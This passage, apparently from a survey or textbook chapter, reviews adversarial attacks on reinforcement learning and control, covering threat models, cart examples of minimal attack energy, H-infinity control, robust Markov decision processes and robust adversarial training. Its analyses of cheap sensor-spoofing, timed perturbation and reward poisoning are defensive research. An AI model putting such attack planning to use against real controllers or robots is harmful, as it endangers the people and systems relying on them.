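A shove changes the observation, the reward and the next state. A false reading has an effect only if it changes the action. A false reward does not change the behaviour of a policy that has finished learning. McMahan and colleagues still count it as damage, because they measure the reward the victim receives. Counting it makes sense if the reward is money, but not if it is only a training signal.

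Two entry points lie outside these four moments. The first is the experience memory, a store of past steps from which many learners draw their training examples. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) includes it in an early threat model for policies built from deep networks. The second is another agent in the same environment. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls the victim's opponent in a two-player game and can influence the victim only through the opponent's moves.

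| Entry point | Goal | Knowledge | Capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observations** | A harmful action in a state the policy normally handles | The current state, and how the policy responds to readings | Alter sensor readings or pixels | Size of each change, number of steps altered |
| **Actions** | A result the policy did not choose | The current state and the chosen action | Alter commands to the motors | Size and number of altered commands |
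| **Dynamics** | A state from which the policy can't recover | How the system responds to pushes | Apply forces, change friction or mass, move obstacles | Force or energy used, size of the change |
| **Rewards and training data** | A learner that adopts a bad policy, or one the attacker has picked | The learning algorithm and the task | Alter rewards or stored experiences | Total change to rewards, share of experiences altered |
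| **Other agents** | A defeat for the victim | How the victim reacts to an opponent | Choose the opponent's moves | Practice games, and whatever the opponent gives up to hurt the victim |

The attacker now needs knowledge of both the agent and its environment, which Behzadan and Munir list separately. Zheng and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, training rewards or value function. But the attacker does see the exact state of the environment at every step, which may be hard to arrange outside a simulator.

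The entry points also overlap. According to *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), an attacker can make a learner learn the wrong dynamics by changing a parameter of the training environment, substituting a false model, or altering the observations from which the learner infers the dynamics. The table sorts attacks by what the attacker changes, so attacks in different rows can teach the learner the same wrong dynamics.

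### The classifier as the one-step case

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes attacks in the terms of optimal control, the study of how to drive a system to a goal at the lowest cost. The system has a state *x*, and the attacker's input *w* moves it from one step to the next:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *w*ₜ)

The attacker minimises the sum of a running cost for each input and a final cost that depends on where the system ends up.

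An attacker needs a single step to attack an image classifier. The initial state is the original image, *w*₀ is the list of changes to its pixels, and the next state is their sum, *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *w*₀. The running cost is the distance between the two images. The final cost is zero if the label has changed and infinite otherwise. The lowest total cost is then the minimal adversarial cost of changing the label.

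Poisoning a classifier that trains once on a fixed data set is also a one-step problem, in which the input is the whole training set. But if the classifier updates after every example, the attacker faces many steps, because each example changes the model that the next one will update. For test-time attacks, Zhu finds the control view most interesting when the attacker acts repeatedly and the order of the actions matters.

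### A sequential minimal adversarial cost

A small invented example shows what happens to the attacker's cost. Let *x* be the distance of a cart from its mark. Control engineers call the system under control the plant, and here the plant is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ

where *u* is the controller's correction and *w* is the attacker's push. The controller uses feedback, *u* = −*Kx*, so a larger *K* means a stronger correction. The cart starts at 0 and fails if *x* reaches 1. The attack costs its energy, the sum of the squared pushes.

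Substituting the feedback rule into the plant gives *x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *K*)*x*ₜ + *w*ₜ. With *K* = 1, the controller cancels each push before the next one arrives, so the attacker has to reach 1 in a single push, with an energy of 1. With *K* = 0.5, half of each push survives to the next step. A push of 0.4 moves the cart to 0.4, the controller brings it back to 0.2, and a push of 0.8 takes it to 1. The total energy is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. With no control, *T* pushes of 1/*T* each reach 1 with a total energy of *T* × 1/*T*² = 1/*T*.

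In general, after *T* steps the cart is at

*w*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *K*)*w*ₜ₋₂ + (1 − *K*)²*w*ₜ₋₃ + …

with *t* = *T*. The least energy that brings this sum to 1 is

1 / [1 + (1 − *K*)² + (1 − *K*)⁴ + … + (1 − *K*)²⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾]

and the attacker achieves it by making each push proportional to the share of it that survives to the end.

| Feedback | One push | Two pushes | Limit over many pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
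| ***K* = 0** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ***K* = 0.5** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| ***K* = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who tested the three controllers with single shoves would rate them as equally robust. A planned attack can take much less effort than a single push, and how much less depends on the feedback. More feedback isn't always better. With *K* = 1.5 the controller overshoots, so the attacker can first push the cart to −0.4. The correction sends it to 0.2, and a push of 0.8 completes the attack. The total effort, measured as the sum of the squared pushes, is again 0.8.

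The order of the pushes also matters. With *K* = 0.5, a push of 0.8 followed by one of 0.4 has the same energy as before but moves the cart only to 0.8.

The benefit of planning also depends on how the attacker measures cost. The sum above is a linear classifier whose features are the pushes and whose threshold is 1. Under Lowd and Meek's linear costs, with *K* = 0.5 and the same cost for every unit of push, the last push has the highest ratio of weight to cost, so the attacker gains nothing by starting earlier. Squared costs penalize large pushes disproportionately, so the attacker does better with several smaller ones. If the only limit is on the size of the largest push, he can eventually defeat the same controller with a constant push slightly above 0.5.

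In the same plant, altering the controller's command by some amount has the same effect as a push of that size. If the attacker instead adds δ to the sensor reading, the controller responds with −*K*(*x* + δ), which amounts to a push of −*K*δ. Over many steps, the least energy the attacker needs is *K*(2 − *K*) with pushes and (2 − *K*)/*K* with false readings. Strengthening the feedback to resist pushes makes the controller more dependent on its sensor, so raising *K* from 0.5 to 1 increases the energy needed for pushes from 0.75 to 1 but reduces the energy needed for false readings from 3 to 1.

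*Heuristic Learning for Co-Design Scheme of Optimal Sequential Attack* (2023) uses a plant of the same form with many components. Its attacker decides at each step which components to compromise and what signal to inject.

### The attacker's problem as planning

If nothing in the plant is random, the attacker can plan all his pushes in advance, and the schedule is a single instance with many features. If the plant is random, a fixed schedule wastes energy because it can't respond to chance events. Suppose *K* = 0.5 and a gust of wind carries the cart to 0.5. An immediate push of 0.75 brings it to 1, using 0.56 units of energy. If the attacker waits one step, the controller pulls the cart back, and the energy needed rises to 0.77. To exploit such gusts, he needs a policy of his own, a rule that maps what he observes to a push.

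McMahan and colleagues show that, for any fixed victim policy, finding the best attack means solving another Markov decision process, in which the victim is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's state records what has happened so far in the current step of the original process, and the actions are the alterations the attacker can make at that point. The reward comes at the end of the original step. Each original step takes four of the attacker's steps, so the attacker's discount factor is γ^(1/4). An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can use any standard planning method. Otherwise, the attacker can train by reinforcement learning, attacking the same policy over many episodes. These episodes serve the same purpose as membership queries to a classifier, but a robot's repeated falls are easier to notice than blocked emails.

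The planning takes time polynomial in the size of the decision process. This is consistent with the NP-hardness of the spammer's problem in Dalvi and colleagues' game, because size means something different in each result. A message with *n* yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ versions, so a decision process with one state per version would be exponentially large in *n*. Walker2D's state is continuous, so an attacker can't list the states and has to approximate.

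McMahan and colleagues' model restricts the attacker to a set of feasible alterations at each moment, which may depend on the current state, but his reward doesn't depend on how large an alteration he makes. An attacker with a limit for the whole episode, such as ten false readings, would also have to keep track of how many he has left and decide when to use them. Good timing can greatly reduce the number of alterations he needs. Behzadan and Munir describe an attack by Lin and colleagues on game-playing policies that waits for states in which the choice of action matters most. It does as much damage by altering a quarter of the observations as by altering all of them.

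Planning is harder for the defender, the leader in a Stackelberg game. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard in general if the attacker can alter observations, because the defender then can't be sure what state it is in. Without observation attacks, the defender can efficiently compute the best defence among policies that use only current information.

Accumulated damage is also a problem when training a policy with attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, leaving the learner with no useful signal, and that the learner learns little from one that is too weak.

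### Do integrity and availability still apply?

Integrity and availability correspond to a spam filter's two kinds of error, but a robot's states aren't divided into malicious and legitimate classes. For an agent, one could say that an attacker violates integrity by steering it to a state of his choice, and availability by lowering its return. McMahan and colleagues' attacker can pursue similar goals, with a reward of −*r* whenever the victim receives *r*, or a reward of 1 whenever the victim does what a target policy would have done.

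But an attacker can both steer a robot and lower its return, whereas the filter's two errors are alternatives. If an attacker lures a cleaning robot past an open office to read the papers on a desk through its camera, and the robot cleans as well as before, he has steered it without lowering its return. An attacker who steers a walking robot into a fall does both. A robot that walks at half its normal speed has a lower return but is still available in the ordinary sense of the word.

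Behzadan and Munir instead define integrity as the agent's ability to learn and carry out policies as its designer intended, and availability as its ability to act or train when needed. Under these definitions, steering and most ways of lowering the return violate integrity, while keeping training from converging violates availability. This matches ordinary security usage better, but it puts most of the attacks in the table into one category, much as the broad definition in the NIST taxonomy does.

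The older distinction is still useful when the agent's task is to tell attackers from everyone else. Han and colleagues, whose work Behzadan and Munir summarise, trained an agent to protect a computer network by isolating infected machines. They studied an attacker who can cause false positives and false negatives in the agent's detector. A false negative hides an infected machine, which helps the malware spread, and a false positive can make the agent isolate a healthy machine.

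### Two lines of descent

Research on hostile inputs reached control policies by two routes. One began with attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors and led to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool deep networks. In early 2017, Behzadan and Munir, followed by Huang and colleagues, used such inputs against policies that play Atari games. Behzadan and Munir reasoned that a deep Q-network, which scores every available action for a given screen, is built much like a deep classifier and should have the same weakness.

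The other route starts in control engineering with H-infinity control, which designs a controller for the worst disturbance the environment might produce. Pinto and colleagues place their method in this line of work. In 2005, the year Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* appeared, Morimoto and Doya brought the H-infinity formulation into reinforcement learning, and Nilim and El Ghaoui published a worst-case method for decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities.

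The bibliography of Pinto and colleagues suggests that the two routes were largely separate. It includes Başar and Bernhard's book on H-infinity control and a paper by Goodfellow and colleagues on adversarial examples, but nothing by Dalvi, by Lowd and Meek, or by Barreno. Indirect influence is still possible, and the Goodfellow paper is itself a link to the other route. But Behzadan and Munir, who approached the subject from security a year later, don't cite those three groups' founding papers either. Their references to work on spam filters and evasion go back only to 2010.

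The two traditions also use threat models for different purposes. In security, attributing a capability to an attacker is a claim about what a real attacker can do, and the claim may be false. Pinto and colleagues suggest giving their adversary "super-powers", such as the ability to change friction suddenly, because this may make it a better training partner. They can also tune the limit on its force as a training parameter, without asking whether anyone could push that hard.

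### Attempts to join them

Alpcan, Rubinstein and Leckie (2016), in *Large-Scale Strategic Games and Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied game theory from engineering to the problem of hostile data. They observed that most related security research dealt with one-shot attacks meant to make a classifier err. Their own games are also static, so they don't address what an attacker gains by acting repeatedly.

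Behzadan and Munir applied the security vocabulary to reinforcement learning and explained where it needs to change. A classifier's defender can look for poisoning by checking whether the training data's distribution has shifted. But a reinforcement learner shifts its own data whenever it explores, so the same check would raise constant false alarms. Many policies also keep some randomness after training, so an odd action is weak evidence of an attack.

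A different proposal came from Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*. Their "threatened" Markov decision process adds an opponent's action *b* to the transition rule and the reward, and gives the defender a belief *p*(*b*|*s*) about what the opponent will do in each state. The defender learns *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*), the expected return when it takes action *a* and the opponent takes *b*, and averages over its belief:

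*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_b *p*(*b*|*s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*)

A minimax defender would use the worst *b* instead. In one test problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between two boxes, and an opponent puts the reward in whichever box it judges the agent less likely to open, based on the agent's past choices. Ordinary Q-learning does badly because it treats the contents of each box as a fact about the environment. An agent that understands the opponent can find the reward every time by opening the box it has favoured less, whereas one that randomises for safety finds it half the time.

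An opponent who anticipates the agent's reasoning can leave it with the wrong box every time. The adjusted spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues has the same weakness. Gallego and colleagues respond with a hierarchy in which a level-*k* player assumes that its opponent reasons at level *k* − 1. In the game of Chicken, where each player does best if the other gives way, an adaptive opponent exploited their level-1 learner but lost to their level-2 learner. The defender still has to guess the opponent's level.

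Zhu's work connects the two traditions most directly. His 2018 paper cites Lowd and Meek alongside texts on optimal control, and he co-wrote the 2023 paper that turns the choice of attack into a decision process. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they know of no systematic review of attacks and defences for deep reinforcement learning, although Behzadan and Munir had written one seven years earlier. The 2025 survey classifies attacks by whether they perturb the state space, the action space, the reward function or the model. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* instead separates attacks on observations from attacks on dynamics, and relates the latter to robust Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the designer assumes the worst. The cart example supports this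 distinction because, with *K* = 0.5, a false reading takes the attacker four times as much energy as a push.

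## Disturbances as an opponent: robust control and robust Markov decision processes

An engineer who builds the cart still has to choose the feedback strength *K*. If nothing pushes the cart, the best *K* returns it to its mark at the lowest cost. Otherwise, the best *K* depends on the pushes, which the engineer usually can't predict. H-infinity control limits the damage that any sequence of pushes can do relative to the sequence's energy. Robust Markov decision processes apply similar worst-case reasoning when a designer doesn't know the exact transition probabilities.

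### The H-infinity bound as a game

Suppose that each step costs *x*² + *u*², so the engineer pays both for being off the mark and for the effort of correcting. The cart starts at its mark. The controller satisfies the H-infinity bound at level γ if every sequence of pushes obeys

Σ (*x*² + *u*²) ≤ γ² Σ *w*²

Control engineers call this level γ, but it is unrelated to the discount factor, which is also written γ. If γ² is 3, disturbances with a total energy of 1 can't cause a total cost above 3.

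Moving everything to the left gives Σ (*x*² + *u*² − γ²*w*²) ≤ 0. In their book on H-infinity control, Başar and Bernhard treat this as a game. The controller chooses *u* to keep the sum low, and nature chooses *w* to make it high, though each push also subtracts γ²*w*² from the sum. The bound holds if nature can't make the sum positive when the cart starts at rest. The game is zero-sum because the subtracted term helps the controller as much as it hurts nature, whereas the spammer's costs in Dalvi and colleagues' game don't count as the other side's gain.

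One reason to prepare for the worst pushes is that errors in the engineer's model can act like them. Morimoto and Doya note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a modelling error makes the real state deviate from the predicted one, and that the controller can treat this deviation as a disturbance. Such disturbances may be strongly correlated, so it can be wrong to model them as independent random noise. For example, suppose the model says the cart follows *x* + *u*, but the real cart follows 1.3*x* + *u*. The controller can treat the difference as a push of 0.3*x*, which always points away from the cart's mark.

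### Solving the game for the cart

Let *Px*² be the total that nature can extract, net of its payments, when the cart is at *x* and both sides play well from then on. (*P* is an unknown number here, not a probability.) It has to satisfy

*Px*² = min over *u* of max over *w* of [*x*² + *u*² − γ²*w*² + *P*(*x* + *u* + *w*)²]

We first solve for nature's push, *w*. Let *y* = *x* + *u* be the position the cart would reach without a push. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *w* = *Py*/(γ² − *P*). This is a maximum only if *P* is less than γ². Otherwise the penalty on *w* grows no faster than the gain from pushing harder, so no finite push is best. Substituting this *w* turns the last two terms into *Py*²/(1 − *P*/γ²).

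The controller then minimises *x*² + *u*² plus that expression. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives *u* = −*Kx*, where

*K* = *P*/(1 + *cP*), with *c* = 1 − 1/γ²

Substituting the controller's choice leaves an equation for *P* alone, the scalar version of what control engineers call a Riccati equation:

*P* = 1 + *P*/(1 + *cP*)

So *K* = *P* − 1. Multiplying out gives *cP*² − *cP* − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is *P* = ½ + √(¼ + 1/*c*).

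If the penalty γ² on disturbances is infinite, nature never pushes the cart. Then *c* = 1, *P* = 1.618 and *K* = 0.618, which is the feedback an engineer would choose for an undisturbed cart. As the penalty falls, *K* rises. At γ² = 2, *c* is ½ and *P* equals γ² exactly. No controller can guarantee a lower ratio. At γ² = 1.9, for instance, the formula gives *P* = 2.04, which exceeds γ², and nature could increase its payoff without limit.

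The next table gives two measures for each controller. The first is the cost of bringing an undisturbed cart back from *x* = 1. Since the distance is multiplied by 1 − *K* at each step, this cost is (1 + *K*²)/(1 − (1 − *K*)²). The second is the highest ratio of cost to disturbance energy that any pushes can produce. For *K* up to 1, the worst case is a long series of equal pushes *w*, under which the cart settles at *w*/*K* and the ratio approaches (1 + *K*²)/*K*².

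| Design | *K* | Cost from *x* = 1 without pushes | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No adversary** | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| **γ² = 5** | 0.725 | 1.650 | 2.904 |
| **γ² = 3** | 0.823 | 1.731 | 2.477 |
| **γ² = 2 (limit)** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Going all the way to the limit raises the undisturbed cost by 24% and lowers the worst-case ratio by 45%. But designing for γ² = 5 lowers the ratio by 20% and raises the undisturbed cost by only 2%. This is because the undisturbed cost is at its minimum at *K* = 0.618, so small changes in *K* hardly affect it, while the worst-case ratio starts to fall immediately.

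Whether the most robust controller does better than the ordinary one depends on the disturbance. If the pushes are independent random gusts that average zero, the long-run cost per unit of energy equals the undisturbed cost in the table, which is 1.618 for the ordinary controller and 2 for the most robust one. In a steady wind, the ordinary controller does much worse, at 3.618 compared with 2.

The worst-case ratio also determines how much modelling error the cart can tolerate. The small-gain theorem, which Morimoto and Doya use to justify the method, covers a loop in which the model's error turns the cart's output into new pushes. If the controller keeps the ratio to γ² or less, the loop stays stable as long as the error's amplification is below 1/γ. For a drift that adds *dx* at each step, this condition becomes *d* < *K*. The ordinary controller can therefore handle drifts below 61.8%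 per step, and the most robust one can handle drifts below 100%.

### An actor, a disturber and a critic

The calculation above requires a known, linear plant. For nonlinear systems there is generally no formula, and earlier methods computed the controller offline from a model. Morimoto and Doya wanted a robot to learn the controller by trial and error. They presented their method at the NIPS conference in 2000, four years before Dalvi and colleagues published their game, and followed it with a journal article in 2005.

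Their learner has three parts: an actor that chooses the motor torque, a disturber that chooses a disturbance, and a critic that estimates the value of each state. At every moment the learner receives the ordinary reward plus γ²*w*², a bonus for withstanding the disturbance. The actor and the disturber both add a little random noise to their choices. If things go better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts its policy towards the noise it just added, and the disturber shifts away from its own. If they go worse, both do the opposite.

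When a model of the inputs is available, the learner can compute both choices from the slope of the value function. The disturber pushes in the direction that lowers the value fastest, with a force proportional to 1/γ², so a lower γ makes the disturber stronger. Morimoto and Doya warn that no suitable policy exists if γ is too low, which is the case for the cart when γ² is below 2.

They first tested the method on a simulated pendulum close to its upright position, where the dynamics are nearly linear and theory gives the exact solution. With γ = 2, the critic's estimates converged to the solution of the Riccati equation, and the actor and disturber came close to their theoretical solutions. Learning was made easier by starting from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable.

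The harder task was to swing a hanging pendulum up and balance it. The robust controller, with γ = 0.22, and an ordinary controller both trained on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The ordinary controller needed fewer swings on that pendulum. When Morimoto and Doya raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded but the ordinary one failed.

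In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto also measured the effect of γ. He trained each controller on the 1 kg pendulum and then looked for the heaviest pendulum it could swing up and stabilise.

| γ | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heaviest pendulum (kg)** | 2.50 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.70 |

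The weight rises steadily as γ falls, as the theory predicts, and an opponent with γ = 0.6 makes hardly any difference.

The thesis also describes a less clear result with a simulated robot of three links and two joints that had to stand up from the floor. With the friction used in training, the ordinary learner stood up in 27 of 100 trials and the robust one in 17. With six times as much friction at the hip, the ordinary learner dropped to 11 and the robust one stayed at 17. Morimoto sees a trade-off between performance in the training setting and robustness to a new one. The results fit that interpretation, but with only 100 trials in each condition, either difference could be due to chance.

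All these tests changed a weight or a friction coefficient. None ran the finished controller against an opponent that searched for its weaknesses, so they measure robustness to distribution shift rather than to attack.

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) avoid having to choose γ by training a controller and an adversary on the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated disturbance energy. The adversary gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the energy does, which discourages the very large disturbances that can make training collapse. They state that this gives no formal H-infinity guarantee, because they evaluate the ratio for one particular adversary and not for the worst possible disturbance.

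They compared it with other training methods on two simulated tasks, using 20 training runs for each method. On a cart balancing a single pole, the new method did worse than an ordinary learner when there was no disturbance, with a cost of 1.91 compared with 0.61, and it wasn't the best under strong forces either. On a cart with a two-link pole, it had the lowest cost at every level of force. With a constant sideways force of 4, the pole fell in 8% of episodes under the new method and in at least 54% under the other methods in the main comparison.

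It also had the lowest cost on the two-link task with no disturbing force, about a thirtieth of the ordinary learner's. Worst-case design can't give this advantage in general, because no controller can have a lower cost without disturbances than the one that is optimal for that case. The ordinary learner must have stopped well short of that optimum. Some of the benefit on this task therefore probably comes from better training, perhaps because the adversary puts the learner in more situations from which it has to recover.

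### Decision processes with uncertain probabilities

A designer can rarely describe all of a system's possible deviations from its model as pushes. In a Markov decision process, it is often easier to give a range for a transition probability. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) points out that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate.

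A robust Markov decision process replaces each transition probability with an uncertainty set, which contains all the probabilities the designer considers possible. The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected return when an opponent picks the worst probabilities in the set. Satia and Lave studied decision processes with uncertain probabilities in 1973, three decades before the first game models of spam filtering. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui later gave the theory its modern form.

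Its central result is a robust version of the recursion for the value function:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × min over *p* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′)]

γ is again the discount factor, and 𝒫(*s*, *a*) is the set of possible distributions over the next state. The only change from the ordinary recursion for an optimal policy is the minimum. For each state and action, nature chooses the distribution that puts as much probability as the set allows on states of low value. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for *V* converges to the solution.

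In the H-infinity game, disturbances can be any size, but larger ones carry a larger penalty for the adversary. In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary can choose any transition probabilities within the uncertainty set without penalty. Work on classifiers shifted in a similar way, from penalizing a spammer for each word changed to limiting the size of the change.

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui describe one version of the game in which nature fixes the transition probabilities once, and another in which it may change them at every step. The fixed version describes most real systems better, but it seems hard to solve when the number of steps is finite. The changing version can be solved and gives a bound on the fixed version's value, an approximation they describe as common in robust control. With a discounted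 return over an infinite horizon, both versions have the same value.

They also prove that the order of play doesn't matter, so nature gains nothing by seeing the policy before it chooses the probabilities. The extra computing time is small, growing only with the logarithm of the required precision. In *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) later found exact algorithms that take only slightly more than linear time for some common types of set.

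The designer still has to choose the sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui advise against giving each probability its own interval, because this can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and make policies too cautious. They prefer to include every distribution *p* that explains the observed frequencies *f* nearly as well as *f* itself does:

Σ *f*(*s*′) log [*f*(*s*′)/*p*(*s*′)] ≤ allowance

Suppose a robot has fallen on 10 of 100 steps. At 95% confidence, the set contains fall probabilities from about 5% to 17%. With 100 falls in 1,000 steps, the range shrinks to 8% to 12%. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) also build a confidence region from past observations and choose the policy with the best worst case over it. If the region contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, then with the same confidence the policy will perform at least as well as its calculated worst case.

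### Rectangularity and a two-state robot

The robust recursion handles each state-action pair separately. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice for one pair doesn't restrict its choice for any other. If one probability can lie between 0.1 and 0.4 and another between 0.2 and 0.8, and all combinations are possible, the set is a rectangle. If both probabilities depend on one hidden factor, the possible combinations may form only a line across that rectangle.

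Suppose a robot is either upright or on the floor, and the discount factor is 0.9. While upright, it can walk, for a reward of 1 per step, or creep, for a reward of 0.6 per step with no risk of falling. On a hard floor, a walking robot has a 10% chance of falling at each step, and a fallen one has a 20% chance of getting up. On a soft floor, which is easier to trip on but also easier to push off from, the chances are 40% and 80%. The designer knows only that the floor is hard, soft or something in between.

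A rectangular set lets nature combine the soft floor's falls with the hard floor's difficulty in getting up. If *v* is the value of being upright and *d* the value of lying on the floor, the equations for a robot that always walks are

*d* = 0.9 × (0.2*v* + 0.8*d*)

*v* = 1 + 0.9 × (0.6*v* + 0.4*d*)

The first gives *d* = 0.643*v*, and the second then gives *v* = 4.38. The table compares this with the values on real floors.

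| | Chance of falling | Chance of getting up | Value of walking | Value of creeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard floor** | 10% | 20% | 7.57 | 6 |
| **Soft floor** | 40% | 80% | 6.95 | 6 |
| **Rectangular worst case** | 40% | 20% | 4.38 | 6 |

Walking is worth at least 6.95 on every possible floor, so a designer who could keep the two probabilities linked would let the robot walk. The robust recursion makes the robot creep instead, to protect it against a combination of probabilities that no possible floor has. Creeping loses between 0.95 and 1.57 in value, depending on the floor.

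Rectangularity can also waste statistical information. Nilim and El Ghaoui start with a single allowance for the shortfall in likelihood of the whole table of transition probabilities under an action. They then calculate how each row, which describes the transitions from one state, could vary if the entire allowance went to that row. The recursion combines these rows, so every row can use the full allowance at once. With 50 states, the combined shortfall can be 50 times what the designer intended.

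A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, links the actions in the same state but still treats different states separately. Suppose a robot can take either of two paths, each worth 10 if clear and 0 if icy, and at most one of them is icy. With a separate set for each action, nature can make both paths icy, and the state is worth 0. With s-rectangularity, nature can make only one path icy and has to choose it without knowing which path the robot will draw. A robot that tosses a coin can then expect 5, while one that always takes the same path still gets 0. An attacker who sees the robot's choice before placing the ice can hold it to 0 either way, so before choosing the set, a designer has to know whether the attacker acts before or after the robot chooses.

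Without any form of rectangularity, the worst-case transition probabilities in one state depend on those in other states, so an algorithm can't treat the states separately. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, and that the best policy may have to be randomised and depend on past states and actions.

Researchers have proposed several intermediate kinds of set to try to keep some links between states without losing tractability. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove that if the rewards can take any form, only sets that are rectangular by state or by state and action are tractable. The other models they examine, including the r-rectangular model, are tractable only under extra assumptions about the rewards. Their 2025 talk, *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents a necessary and sufficient condition for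 tractability. Designers previously had no systematic way to check for tractability. Checking every floor is easy for the two-state robot, but with thousands of states a designer may have to accept the creeping policy.

### Can a designer treat nature as an attacker?

Pinto and colleagues treat modelling errors as forces applied by an opponent. Real errors are not chosen by an opponent, so the case for this approach depends on which disturbances could arise by chance.

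Treating nature as an opponent is sensible for the cart, even though nothing is trying to harm it, because the worst-case disturbance can occur naturally. The most harmful disturbance for the ordinary controller is a constant push, which a steady wind or a sloping floor can produce. A drift proportional to *x* always pushes the cart away from the mark, as an opponent would. An engineer who assumed independent gusts would choose *K* = 0.618 and be wrong by more than a factor of two about the cost in a steady wind.

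For the two-state robot, the same assumption leads to a worse policy, because it guards against a floor that softens whenever the robot stands up and hardens whenever it falls. A real floor doesn't react like that. A person who controlled the floor's stiffness could make it do so, and creeping would then be the right policy. The rectangular set is therefore an accurate threat model for such an attacker but too pessimistic for an ordinary floor.

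Nilim and El Ghaoui's results suggest that this pessimism comes from nature's freedom to combine the worst probability in one state with the worst in another, rather than from its ability to react to the policy. In a rectangular set, nature does just as much harm in the long run if it chooses before seeing the policy or fixes its probabilities permanently. A designer who wants to model nature more accurately should therefore look for hidden factors that affect several states at once, and try to measure them. For the robot, that factor is the floor's softness, which a single test would measure.

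A spammer loses something real with each added word, and a designer can misjudge how much. The penalty γ² on a disturbance such as wind represents no real loss, so it has no true value to estimate. The engineer chooses γ² according to how much undisturbed performance they are willing to give up, and can use the table for the cart to decide.

### What the guarantee covers

If a controller satisfies the H-infinity bound, the bound holds for every sequence of pushes on the cart, including one planned by an attacker who knows the controller perfectly. The engineer doesn't need to predict the attacker's aims or worry about adaptive attacks, as long as the attacker only pushes the cart and the plant behaves as modelled. The same is true of a robust Markov decision process for any attacker whose influence on the transitions stays within the uncertainty set.

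However, the guarantee limits total cost, and an attacker may have a different goal. Suppose again that he wins if the cart reaches *x* = 1. With *K* = 0.618, that position adds 1.38 to the cost in a single step, so the bound implies that he needs an energy of at least 1.38/3.618, or 0.38. He actually needs 0.85, so an engineer who relied on the bound alone would underestimate the energy required by more than half.

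The guarantee can fail completely when its assumptions don't hold. The cart's controller can counter a push of any size only because the model puts no limit on its motor. If the motor can correct by at most 1 per step, a single push of 3 takes more than one step to cancel, and constant pushes above 1 carry the cart away permanently. The creeping robot has a guaranteed value of 6 because its designer assumed that it never falls while creeping. If someone trips it on one step in five, and it gets up with a probability of 20%, its value drops to 3.65.

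The 95% confidence of Wiesemann and colleagues' policy depends on an accurate record of how the system behaved, so an attacker who can tamper with past observations can undermine it. If the attacker removes most of the falls from the record, the region may exclude the true probabilities, and the policy will then be optimal for the wrong set.

False sensor readings are the most serious omission for a controller that relies on feedback. In the general H-infinity problem, the controller's measurement may differ from the state, and an engineer can include false readings among the disturbances. But Morimoto and Doya assume that the controller observes the state exactly, and the Riccati equation for the cart relies on the same assumption. The most robust controller uses stronger feedback than the ordinary one, which makes the cart more dependent on its sensor. As a result, the energy an attacker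 needs when using false readings falls from 2.24 with the ordinary controller to 1 with the most robust one.

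## Training a policy against a learned disturbance

An engineer can find the worst pushes on the cart, and the best feedback against them, in a page of algebra. No such calculation is available for Walker2D, because its feet hit the ground and slip and its controller is a neural network. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the method of Pinto and colleagues, instead trains a second neural network to find the worst pushes by trial and error.

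### The training loop

The policy that the designer wants to use is called the protagonist. It and the adversary play a zero-sum Markov game in which both see the full state at every step. Exact methods for solving the game take time exponential in the number of possible actions. Pinto and colleagues therefore approximate a solution by training the players in turn:

1. Both networks start with random weights.
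2. With the adversary fixed, the program runs the two against each other for a batch of episodes and uses the results to improve the protagonist. It may do this several times.
3. With the protagonist fixed, the program improves the adversary in the same way.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, for 500 rounds in most tasks.

Each improvement step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could overfit to a fixed adversary's pushes.

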